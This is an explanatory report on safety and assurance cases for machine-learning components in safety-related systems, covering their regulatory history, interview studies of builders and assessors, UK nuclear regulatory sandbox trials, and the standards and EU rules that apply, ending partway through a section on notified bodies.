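# Safety evidence and assurance cases for AI: what builders must produce and what assessors need to judge it

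## What an assurance case is and who reads it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, chemical plants and oil platforms have had to write safety cases for decades. More recently, researchers, governments and AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

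Two parties depend on the assurance case. The builder develops the AI component, or the system around it, and must show that it is safe enough. An independent assessor judges whether the builder has done so. The AI is safety-related, meaning that its failure could contribute to harm to people, property or the environment. One example is a camera system that stops a forklift when somebody walks in front of it.

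*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives that define "safe enough", the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. The reader presumes the system is unsafe until given convincing reasons to think otherwise. A safety case must therefore explain in writing why the tests and practices it cites are enough, so test reports or a checklist of good practices alone do not qualify.

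### A small example

*Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), uses a one-line requirement from a process plant: the software shall trip (shut down) the reactor on high pressure. This is a safety requirement, a property that an engineer can check and that keeps a hazard under control. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, in this case pressure rising towards the vessel's limit. For mining machinery, *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk to accept.

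Lundteigen then shows which hardware carries out the requirement. A pressure transmitter, PT-101, feeds channel 5 of a particular input card. A safety controller runs the shutdown logic, and an output card sends the command to a valve, XV-101. Anyone who doubts that the plant meets the requirement can trace the path from the transmitter to the valve.

A safety case for this function might open with the claim that, during normal production, the trip keeps the risk of a burst vessel acceptably low. A claim is a statement that can be true or false and needs support. The argument breaks this first claim into smaller ones: the transmitter measures the pressure correctly, the logic commands a shutdown above the limit, the valve closes before the pressure gets too high, and all of them work often enough. The evidence is recorded results, such as a calibration certificate, a log of software tests,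 timings of the valve and failure records from the plant. "During normal production" is part of the operating conditions, which are the environments, inputs and uses for which the builder claims safety.

Evidence can be sound and still not support the claim. If the engineers timed the valve with clean water and the reactor holds something sticky, the timings are correct but nearly useless. A reader can catch this mismatch by checking the argument.

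### From fixed rules to a burden of proof

The older way to regulate danger is to prescribe precautions. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, quotes a British regulation of 1965 on power presses: after setting the tools, nobody could use the press until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Wilkinson contrasts this with a line from the Factories Act 1961, "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", which sets a goal and leaves the employer to work out which parts are dangerous and how to fence them. Many people credited the press regulations, along with the inspectors who enforced them, with a dramatic fall in accidents. But power presses resemble one another and their dangers were familiar, whereas a large plant with its own layout, chemicals and history of modifications is harder to cover with one list of precautions.

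British regulators moved towards making the operators of such plants do the analysis. Nuclear plant licences under a 1965 Act came to require the operator to keep an adequate safety case. After an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and a chemical release struck Seveso in Italy in 1976, European and then British rules required onshore chemical sites to write safety reports. None of these requirements covered the offshore oil industry.

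On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental, set off fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, summarised its findings to the House of Commons on the day they were published in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). The underlying causes were failures of communication and weak management control. Senior managers had been "too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained". Government inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions, but Cullen complained that the system put too little weight on auditing how the company managed safety.

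*Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first of Cullen's 106 recommendations, that every operator be required to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. The case would have to demonstrate, among other things, that the operator had identified the major hazards and provided appropriate controls.

The main change was the requirement to "demonstrate". *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), written while Barrell ran the new offshore division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), contrasts this with the onshore reports, which only had to give certain information. An offshore operator could leave out a precaution if its cost and trouble were wholly disproportionate to the risk, but "the burden of proof remains with the duty-holder". Barrell concluded that the regulator must formally accept or refuse each case,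 because it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then not rule on it. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), running an installation on the UK continental shelf without an accepted case would be unlawful after 30 November 1995.

The two styles of regulation overlap. Cullen expected some detailed rules to remain. Wilkinson points out that once the regulator accepts a case, the operator commits an offence by running the plant differently from how the case describes. The operator has in effect written prescriptive rules for one installation.

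It is hard to establish how well this worked. In the HSE evaluation, nine of 21 companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and managers generally approved of the idea. Compliance cost the industry an estimated £1.2–1.4 billion to the end of 1995. HSE also reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, but its analysts took the risk figures from a limited number of the safety cases themselves, so this is weaker evidence than a fall in accidents would be. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases in general are effective, although practitioners mostly believe in them, and note that some critics think a case can give false assurance. Thompson and Taylor, two consultants in the trade, complain that some documents run to 800 to 1,000 pages and satisfy the regulator's specialists but are of little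 use to the people on the platform.

### Who claims what, and who decides

Different parties make different claims about the same machine. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) distinguishes three of them, with examples that can be combined into one. A manufacturer builds a fleet of driverless transport robots and buys a component that uses an infrared camera to detect workers.

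The component supplier claims only that the detector reports workers correctly if certain assumptions hold. One assumption is that a worker's body heat shows through whatever the worker is wearing. The manufacturer, or system builder, claims that the whole fleet is acceptably safe for its intended use. It can build on the supplier's case, but it cannot ensure that the assumption about clothing holds, so it passes the assumption on as a restriction on use. The operator, the company that runs the robots, claims that the fleet is acceptably safe as actually used in its own hall with its own staff. If the heating fails and everyone puts on a thick insulated coat, the supplier's claim no longer applies, and only the operator is there to notice.

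The remaining parties, who act as judges, are the independent safety assessor, the notified body and the regulator. The assessor examines the case and the work behind it. In Sammarco and Fries's scheme, the assessor's verdict is acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. The assessor lists where evidence is missing, insufficient or inappropriate, and the builder must correct those problems. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state designates to carry out conformity assessments, the legal procedures that show a product meets the rules for its market. Where the law requires an outside body, the notified body decides whether the product passes. A regulator decides whether an activity may start or continue, and can stop it.

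The roles are less clearly separated for frontier models. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it and a decision-maker acts on it. But the reviewer may work for the developer, and the decision-maker may be the developer's own board.

Sammarco and Fries, adapting the general international standard for electronic safety systems, define three kinds of independent assessor. An independent person has no part in, or direct responsibility for, the work under assessment. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. A third party has separate management and other resources, but it can be a division or subsidiary of the same company. Which kind an assessment needs depends on the safety integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorous the measures against failure must be. For the three levels in the mining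 scheme, Sammarco and Fries highly recommend an independent person at the lowest, a person or a department at the middle, and a department or a third party at the top. At the top level they also advise against relying on one independent person.

Circumstances that call for more independence than the grade alone suggests include greater complexity, novel technology, the lack of a standardised design, little experience with similar designs and no service history. A new machine-learning component in a safety function will often meet most of these conditions.

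### Why machine learning upsets ordinary software assurance

Making a safety argument for the reactor trip is easy because people specified it, wrote it and can read it. In machine learning, a training procedure instead adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well on a large set of examples. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, traces the effects of this difference through the whole development process.

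Ordinary assurance relies on a full specification, which describes what the system should do for every input, and any departure from it is a failure. But builders typically use machine learning for tasks where nobody can write such a specification. "Identify humans in an image" is a requirement, but it doesn't specify what to do with a reflection, or with a boot sticking out from behind a crate. Adelard remarks that if someone could state the right output for every possible input, an ordinary program could probably do the job. In practice, the training data serve as the specification, and they may not match what the designer meant.

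No one can trace the designer's intention into the finished model, because no engineer wrote any weight or group of weights to meet a given requirement. Reviewers can inspect the program that runs the model, and even prove that it will not crash, but the learned behaviour is in the weights.

This also changes how engineers have to think about failure. A software fault is systematic: the same input produces the same failure each time, and removing the fault removes the failure. A trained model is systematic too, in principle. But since nobody can say in advance which inputs will trip it up, Adelard finds it more practical to treat its failures as if they were random. Repair is harder as well. A programmer can correct one faulty line and test what it touches, whereas retraining a model to fix one error changes its behaviour across all inputs and may well introduce new errors, so the builder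 has to repeat all the tests. (Adelard mostly sets aside models that go on learning in service, because their builders would have to show that every possible future change is safe.)

Testing cannot make up the difference. An engineer can learn a great deal about the pressure trip by testing a few values on either side of the limit, because the logic in between is visible and simple. But a greyscale picture of only ten by ten pixels, with 256 shades for each, has more than 10^240 possible versions, and a real camera frame has far more, so testers can try only a tiny fraction. They also cannot safely assume that a model that handles two inputs correctly will handle the inputs between them correctly, because its output can change abruptly and in odd places.

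Adler and Klaes estimated in 2022 that models have an error rate of between one in ten and one in 1,000 on common classification tasks, even after many of the usual precautions. They compare this with the general standard, under which a safety function at the highest integrity level should fail on only between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 demands. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a misclassification is not always dangerous, but the gap is wide. Adler and Klaes also doubt that a new table of approved measures for AI would close it, because the existing tables for software never state how effective their measures have to be and so give no benchmark for AI measures to match. They prefer an assurance case, in which the builder argues that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient.

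In British nuclear practice, any computer-based safety system needs two kinds of support, and machine learning weakens both. The first is production excellence, which is evidence that the builder worked to high standards at every stage. Good practice for AI development is still unsettled, and following it would not remove faults as reliably as it does in ordinary software. The second is independent confidence-building, a separate and thorough examination of the finished system. For a trained model, that examination is often limited to testing it from the outside.

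Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems, because software was less transparent than wired relays and its faults could stay hidden for years. The first edition of the general standard came out in 1998, and programmable safety systems are now routine. AI may eventually be accepted too, but the profession accepted software largely by insisting on explicit specifications, readable code and simple designs, which a trained model lacks. On Lundteigen's reading, the current edition, from 2010, rules AI out for these reasons.

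### What the builder knows and the assessor does not

Wilkinson assumes that the operator of an installation will always know it better than any regulator, and sees this as a point in favour of safety cases, because the operator has to learn more to prepare one. While writing its case, one offshore operator found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on the problem before the regulator had examined anything.

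Assessors start from the documents. Lundteigen says an outside assessment of a plant's safety system typically takes one or two people a few days of preparation and a day or two of visits and interviews. They spot-check the main documents because they cannot read them all. But the documents can be misleading. Wilkinson reports that some well-managed installations had safety cases that did not show how good they were, while some poor ones had cases that made conditions look better than they were.

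A builder who has spent years on a system and watched it work has many reasons to trust it, some of them good. Occidental said that Piper Alpha, the oil platform that exploded in 1988, was well run. The assessor has to search the same material for reasons to doubt, such as a test that nobody ran or an assumption about clothing that nobody passed on. With machine learning, the builder still knows far more than the assessor, including which data the team threw away and which training runs went wrong. But the builder often cannot explain why the model produces its outputs, so the assessor cannot settle every doubt by asking.

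## What builders and assessors say they need

Several research groups have asked builders and assessors what would help them. Most of this work consists of small interview studies, which show what people say they do and want, but not whether following those practices and preferences produces better assurance cases.

The largest study comes from Norway. *The many faces of safety cases* (Stålhane and Myklebust, 2023) reports on group video interviews with 35 risk experts from 17 companies and organisations, 13 of them Norwegian or Swedish. More than 15 of the experts were assessors, more than 15 wrote safety cases, and about half had held more than one role. That is a good mix, but the paper gives its results as counts of companies, so readers can't tell whether the assessors agreed with the people who wrote safety cases. The counts also mostly record what came up in conversation, so a company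 that didn't mention reusing old safety cases has not necessarily rejected the idea. The sample included nobody who does hands-on work on a safety-critical system, such as a programmer or a mechanical engineer.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) studied a smaller group in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* They invited 45 people, and nine accepted: two software developers, two safety analysts, three researchers and two assessors from a US federal certifying agency. Between them, they had experience with cars, railways, medical devices and aviation.

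### When to start, and with what

Thirteen of the 17 companies wanted work on the safety case to begin as early as possible, ideally on the first day of the project. Seven of the nine practitioners gave Cheng and colleagues the same advice. The timing matters because projects make many of their important decisions early, and the people writing the case need information that only the project can supply. But only three of the 17 companies developed the case continuously alongside the product.

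The effort required may explain part of the gap. Stålhane and Myklebust describe a common view of the safety case as bureaucracy that takes effort away from "real engineering work", although only five companies said that a good one takes a lot of time. The nine practitioners pointed more to process and tools. They said that the safety case sat outside the normal development routine and that the software for creating and reviewing large cases was poor.

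The companies disagreed about what to write first. A safety plan sets out how the project will meet its safety requirements. Five companies would write the plan first and then use the safety case to show that the project had met each requirement. Eleven would start with the safety case, because its claims and arguments tell the planners what evidence the project has to produce. (One company did not raise the matter.)

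The majority has a good point, at least about the claims. For example, engineers who first write down the claim that a reactor's shutdown valve closes in time with the real contents are unlikely to plan a test with clean water. Nobody can write the whole case at the start, so one company's solution was to write a preliminary safety case and expand it into the full one as the project proceeds.

### What the document is for

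Thirteen companies and seven of the nine practitioners valued the safety case as a means of communication. One of the US assessors described it as a way to present a design "to somebody who doesn't know anything about it". It also helps the assessor tell the manufacturer more precisely what is wrong. Inside a company, the case can help programmers understand why they have to add a redundant sensor, for example. Because they know the code, they may then come up with a better solution.

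Builders and assessors may still want different documents. Ten companies said they needed a safety case to show they had followed all relevant standards and regulations. Stålhane and Myklebust say that whoever writes a safety case can end up acting like the supplier's lawyer, and one company told them that a safety case proves nothing and only describes how the team worked. The other US assessor wanted logically divided claims, a defensible argument and evidence tailored to that argument. Some of the nine practitioners also worried that manufacturers, who choose their own arguments, can overlook or leave out whole aspects of safety.

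It might help with this if the builder also wrote a negative safety case, which opens with "The system is unsafe if…". Stålhane and Myklebust propose this mainly for planning maintenance and for moving a system to a new environment, and no standard requires it.

Only eight of the 17 companies said they kept links between the parts of the product and the parts of the safety case. Without these links, an engineer who changes a component cannot easily see which claims depended on it, and the case may no longer match the system. Cheng and colleagues' interviewees shared this worry, rating managing change as the second most important of seven challenges, behind the size of large cases. The ratings are rough, though. The paper's average scores for the benefits of assurance cases are arithmetically possible only if seven of the nine people answered.

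### How much of this holds for AI

None of the 17 companies built AI systems, so how far the findings apply to AI is a matter of judgement. The advice to start early should apply at least as strongly, because a team can reword a requirement late in a project but can hardly reconstruct why it discarded a batch of images a year earlier. Links between the product and the assurance case matter just as much for AI, but a claim cannot point to particular weights, so it has to point to a dataset, a training run and a version of the model.

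Compliance with standards carries over least well to AI. The companies could rely on long-established standards for ordinary electronics and software, but those standards contain little guidance on choosing training data.

*Which Chapters and Topics Should Be Included in a Safety Case?* (2025), from the same two Norwegian institutions, suggests some of what the older cases lacked. It starts from the six-part safety case in a European railway standard and draws on regulations, literature and interviews with safety experts. It proposes keeping the old structure and adding a good deal to it, including separate parts for the operating conditions, the concept of operation, an AI safety report, and human oversight.

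More basically, builders of machine learning say they do not know how to specify what they need. In another study, researchers interviewed ten people, two of them academics, about training data and runtime monitors (checks that watch a model while it operates) for critical systems. The companies involved ranged from a local start-up to a multinational. The researchers then tried out their findings in a workshop with 13 people, three of whom they had already interviewed.

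Six of the ten said that requirements were missing for how varied or complete the data should be. One was required to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Three blamed unclear operating conditions, which make it impossible to say what the data should cover. Five said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing models. One of them explained that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but regulates only the process for software.

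Interviewees had similar problems with monitors. Five struggled to define what a monitor should check, partly because a model's reported confidence in an output need not match the chance that the output is right. Four could see only the model's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier withheld the details for commercial reasons. The builder then cannot pass those details on to an assessor. The researchers later recommended avoiding such restrictive secrecy. Of six specialists in a follow-up survey, four agreed with this recommendation, one was neutral and one disagreed.

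ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, came out in 2024. For a thesis at Chalmers University, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed industry professionals in two rounds about applying it. The thesis still describes AI safety as a significant challenge for development teams.

*AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarises work with industry partners in the automotive, finance and food sectors. Many in Germany treat one AI assessment catalogue as the de facto standard, but it runs to about 160 pages and suits a final assessment better than the development phase. The partners wanted specific tools, instructions they could act on and clearly defined performance thresholds.

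### What assessors of AI lack

The research includes few AI assessors. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 experts, of whom 14 were technical specialists from industry, eight were researchers and only four were assessors. The interviews are also fairly old, dating from August to November 2022.

The interviewees' main theme is change. An assessor can seldom predict how new training data will alter a model, and the interviewees said that the entire system often has to be examined again after retraining. Conditions around the system can also change while the system stays the same, such as when the lighting shifts or a production machine wears out, so an assessor needs to know about those conditions as well as the product.

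Some gaps will remain however much the builder discloses. One data scientist described a system that measured people's steps to detect illness and performed well in testing. In use, it failed on a person whose rare illness changed how they moved, and the developers at first suspected the measuring device. No assessor could have asked for test results on a case nobody had thought of. Brecker and colleagues recommend that assessors state such limits openly, along with the scope and conditions under which their verdict holds.

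Assessors also lack clear standards to judge against, a consistent complaint among the compliance experts interviewed for *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models assess compliance with the EU's AI Act. Many of the experts did find the Act's provisions on technical documentation among the clearest guidance available. Some said that a company might put this documentation together for the assessment, from business records and interviews with staff. The 13 companies wanted nearly the opposite. Documents put together afterwards can contain only what somebody wrote down or still remembers.

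Good documentation helps assessors only if they are allowed to see it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for an assessor's report, with a rating from 1 to 4 for the whole system and for each of five stages, from formulating the problem to monitoring after deployment. A 1, the lowest rating, means that the assessor did not have enough access to carry out the evaluation. A 2 means that the assessor had adequate access and found that the system fell short of baseline industry expectations. This is sensible because a builder who withholds data gets a lower rating than one who shares poor data.

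In the second study that Fresz and colleagues summarise, fifteen experts discussed explainability methods in interviews. These methods are meant to show why a model produced a given output. The experts thought they can reveal errors such as biases, but cannot settle whether a model is safe to use. Fresz and colleagues conclude that certification will rely mainly on examining how the builder made the system, which again depends on records.

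### Regulators and operators work through mock cases

Interviewees tend to talk about many systems at once. To get closer to real decisions, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency worked through mock assurance cases with the nuclear industry, a method they call regulatory sandboxing. Their report on the 2023 pilot, *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, covers two applications. In one, AI would help find defects in plant structures. In the other, it would supervise or control robot arms in a glovebox, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material.

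Adelard drafted the mock cases, and the participants picked four difficult topics for each application. They thought nobody could yet put a reliability figure on the AI component itself. ONR and the Environment Agency therefore say that where a failure could have significant consequences, the analysis should set the component's probability of failure to 1 and rely on the rest of the system for safety. For the glovebox, the key change was a containment strong enough to withstand any force a faulty robot arm could exert.

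ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a second, seven-month trial that ended in March 2026. According to ONR's announcement, more than 20 people from ten organisations took part, including other regulators and four nuclear companies. They considered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that perform a single task and stay fixed after training. They held a two-hour online workshop, a half-day online session and a full day in person for each use case. The mock case rested on three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will continue to meet them.

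Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company behind the Hinkley Point C power station brought the first use case, in which a model does the first reading of weld radiographs. A qualified radiographer would review every film the model flags as having a defect that needs action, but only a sample of those it clears. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting such a defect, shown with 95% confidence. On the simplest calculation, the model would have to find 29 out of 29 test defects, because a model that detects exactly 90% of defects would do so less than 5% of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047).

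But the calculation holds only if the 29 resemble the defects that occur in service, and good manufacturing produces few real defects to test on. Any defect the model misses also goes into the group that people check least. The developers trained and tested the models without any images of normal welds, so the tests don't show how often the system would raise a false alarm.

Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services brought two waste applications. In one, a model estimates how runny sludge is from video of falling drops, and an operator then decides how far to fill a storage skip. The preliminary goal is to get at least two out of every three drops right. In the other, a model picks out particular items for sorting. People now do this by hand and, with the help of radiation checks, put nothing in the wrong category. The current model's detection performance is about 80%. A separate gamma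 detector would check the items the model identified, but on that description it might not catch the ones the model missed.

None of these figures contradicts the 2023 conclusion. A detection rate on test images measures performance under test conditions, and further argument is needed to infer from it how often the whole system will fail in service.

### What the regulators asked for, and what stayed open

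ONR first raised the need for people, among both regulators and operators, who combine specialist knowledge of AI with a deep understanding of the application. A company that buys a model must be able to judge it and understand how it fails, because the company remains legally accountable. Suppliers may object on intellectual-property grounds when asked for evidence and performance figures; a similar objection came up in the interviews on training data. ONR advises companies to consider this early in the relationship, along with how the supplier will trace and control updates.

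The builder should decide at the start whether images from other applications, or synthetic images, can make up for a shortage of images of real defects. The requirements must also balance missed defects, which are a safety risk, against false alarms, which cause extra work.

The human role needs the same early attention. ONR asks for clear limits on what the person and the AI may each decide, and for users to know when to step in. Users will miss errors if they trust the system too much and lose its benefits if they trust it too little. Staff who rely on a model for years may also lose the skill they would need when it is unavailable.

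Finally, the operator must compare the AI with the alternatives over the system's whole life and show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. This will be hard because little real-world data exists to support such comparisons. The commercial case is easier to make. Industry estimates put the savings at around £20 million for weld inspection on a typical new power station and more than £400 million for waste sorting.

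ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. This result is modest because the participants had limited information, the timetable restricted the topics and the chance to bring in more suppliers, and nobody had yet built the training set for the sludge model. Whether any of the applications can meet its safety requirements depends on detailed design that has yet to be done. The trial did not produce a common standard of evidence, so in the near term each application will probably have to define its own. ONR also cites research it commissioned, which found no suitable way so far to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. However, ONR now sees signs that careful system design may be enough in some applications.

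The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and an independent team will judge any real application. A government innovation fund paid for the trial, which had the stated aim of speeding up deployment. ONR calls the trial a success, but a better test will be how far the applications have got by the review planned for early 2027.

### What each side needs, and when

No study here asked a builder and an assessor of the same AI system what each needed, so the table below combines answers from different sources. "Studies" means that interviewees or trial participants asked for the item or described it as missing, or that the researchers recommended it on that basis. "Inference" means that the row follows from the rest of the evidence but nobody reported it directly.

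| Item | What the builder needs to know early | What the assessor needs to see later | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Where, by whom and in what conditions people will use the system | The limits of the claim, including surroundings that could change | Studies: the training-data interviews, Brecker and colleagues |
| Requirements | What the component must achieve, with thresholds and a balance between misses and false alarms | A link from each requirement to the evidence that the system meets it | Studies: Fresz and colleagues, ONR, Stålhane and Myklebust |
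| Data | How much variety is enough, and what to do about rare cases | Where the data came from and how well they match the operating conditions | Studies: the training-data interviews, ONR |
| Tests | Which results the main claims will depend on | Results that bear directly on each claim | Studies: Stålhane and Myklebust, Cheng and colleagues |
| Rationale | Which decisions to write down at the time, with the reasons | Why the builder chose this design over the alternatives | Mixed: ONR asks for the comparison; recording reasons at the time is inference |
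| Known weaknesses | Who keeps the list of failures and doubts, starting with the first experiments | The full list, with what the rest of the system does about each entry | Mostly inference; Brecker and colleagues recommend stating limits openly |
| Changes | Which changes to the model, data or surroundings will call for new tests | A record of each change and the claims it affects | Studies: Stålhane and Myklebust, Cheng and colleagues, ONR |

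## Finding out which rules apply and who will assess

The evidence a builder must produce, and who will judge it, depend first on the product. The same model for detecting people falls under different rules in a forklift, a car and an aircraft. In the European Union, the forklift falls under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, while cars and aircraft have their own laws. The regulation also excludes machinery specially designed for nuclear installations if complying with it could undermine nuclear safety. Frontier models fall under other laws, such as California's, which applies to the companies that develop them.

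These laws mostly state goals and leave the engineering detail to standards, and the standards for safety-critical software long predate machine learning.

### How certification of ordinary software works

The standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. Engineers first assign the software a level based on how its failure would affect the aircraft, from Level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines which objectives the builder has to show are met, for instance that the source code meets its detailed requirements. There are 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C, 26 at Level D and none at Level E. Someone other than the developer has to check 30 of the objectives at Level A, compared with five at Level C. The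 aviation authority, or a specialist it authorises, audits the plans and records during development and decides whether the software passes.

DO-178C requires the builder to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. The builder must also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. Because the tests come from the requirements, code that no test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or unnecessary code.

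At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at Level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a truck brakes if it is moving and somebody is in front of it. Three tests are enough for Level A: moving with somebody in front, moving with nobody in front, and stationary with somebody in front.

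Many industrial safety standards are based on IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers work out how far a safety function has to reduce the risk, which gives a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A function that rarely has to act must fail on fewer than one demand in ten at level 1, and the limit becomes ten times stricter with each level. But Adler and Klaes point out that engineers use these targets only for random hardware faults. Software faults all count as systematic, and IEC 61508 has tables of techniques for those.

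Each row of a table lists a technique, and each column shows how strongly the standard recommends it at one integrity level. For example, from level 2 the standard highly recommends running every statement, and from level 3 it highly recommends taking every branch. An engineer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission. The engineer can often choose between combinations of techniques, and the assessor checks the choice and the records. Higher levels require a more independent assessor, much as in the mining scheme.

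ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Its levels run from A to D and depend on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that could happen, and whether the driver could still prevent it. It also has tables of techniques. At level D, the assessor must be independent of the development department in management, resources and authority to release the product, but may work for the same company. ISO 26262 requires a safety case too, so a standard can combine fixed measures with an argument.

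### Which demands fail for a learned model

Traceability fails first, because a builder can trace a requirement to the model as a whole but not to any specific part of it that an assessor could inspect.

Structural coverage fails more misleadingly, because it is easy to achieve. The program that runs a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add numbers, so processing one photograph of an empty corridor will run nearly all of it. The coverage report will then show close to 100%, although nobody has tested whether the model recognises a crouching person. Code review has the same weakness because it also covers the program and not the weights.

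Much of the rest still works, because the hazard analysis, hardware rules, version control and independence of the people who check the work do not depend on readable code. IEC 61508 has almost nothing on AI. One row in its software tables covers using AI to correct faults, which is listed as "not recommended" from level 2 upwards.

### What standards bodies have added for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, connects AI to the IEC 61508 family. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet the existing functional-safety standards. Class II cannot meet them fully, but engineers can identify other methods that make up the difference. Class III has no known adequate methods. A separate scale describes how the AI is used, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on safety. The builder considers the class and the use together, so an opaque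 model may be acceptable in a role where it can do little harm. A successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft in 2025.

TR 5469 cannot require an assurance case, because an ISO technical report only gives information. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless say in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that it does require one. The account by Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* is more accurate. They found that neither TR 5469 nor TS 22440 considers safety cases.

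The road-vehicle standards are clearer. ISO/PAS 8800, which draws on a large research project with the German car industry, makes an argument for the AI system's safety a central deliverable. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, is entirely about the safety case. It focuses on autonomous road vehicles and lists what the case must cover, but doesn't prescribe techniques or a pass mark. A builder can use compliance with ISO 26262 as part of the case. Wolny and colleagues know of only one standard that covers all safety aspects of AI across sectors, the German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61, which is also built around safety cases.

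Aviation has mostly kept to setting objectives. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning, which replaces the objectives that do not work for learned models with new ones for data, training and testing, called "learning assurance". In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI. SAE, a US standards body, and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for models that do not learn in operation. It was still a draft in 2025.

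Adler and Klaes noted in 2022 that EASA's guidance did not explicitly mention assurance cases, although a NASA report had judged them the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous aircraft. DO-178C lets a builder use an assurance case to justify an alternative method.

| Document | Covers | Status | Requires an assurance case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | In use since 2011 | No, but allows one to justify an alternative method |
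| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | Current edition 2010 | No |
| ISO 26262 | Electronics and software in road vehicles | Current edition 2018 | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in functional safety | Published 2024, information only | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in functional safety | Draft in 2025 | No, according to Wolny and colleagues |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published 2024 | Yes |
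| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly road vehicles | First published 2020 | Yes |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Autonomous systems in any sector | German application rule | Yes |
| EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Second version 2024, rules proposed 2025 | No |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems | Draft in 2025 | No |

Forklift builders therefore have the least guidance. The standards on how to argue that a learned model is safe are mostly about cars, and the usual machinery standards do not mention safety cases.

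### A person detector under EU law

Suppose a company makes a camera unit for forklifts and sells it to several truck makers. The unit uses a trained model to find people in the picture and brakes the truck when somebody is too close. The model does not change after training.

The company must first establish whether the camera unit is a safety component. Under the Machinery Regulation, a component qualifies if its maker intends it for a safety function and sells it separately, its failure would endanger people, and the machine can work without it. Software can qualify. The camera unit meets all these conditions.

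The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has its own definition of a safety component, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. Under the accompanying recital, a system meant only for user assistance or convenience has no safety function. Even if a seller describes the unit as a convenience for the driver, it could still qualify under the second test because its failure could endanger somebody.

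The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the older Machinery Directive governs what companies put on the market.

#### When a notified body is compulsory

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists, in two parts, the categories of product with a serious inherent risk. A notified body must always take part in assessing Part A products. The builder may assess a Part B product itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to the draft April 2026 minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission. Otherwise a notified body is compulsory. A standard is harmonised for this purpose once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Following such a standard is voluntary, but authorities presume that a product built to it meets the requirements the standard covers.

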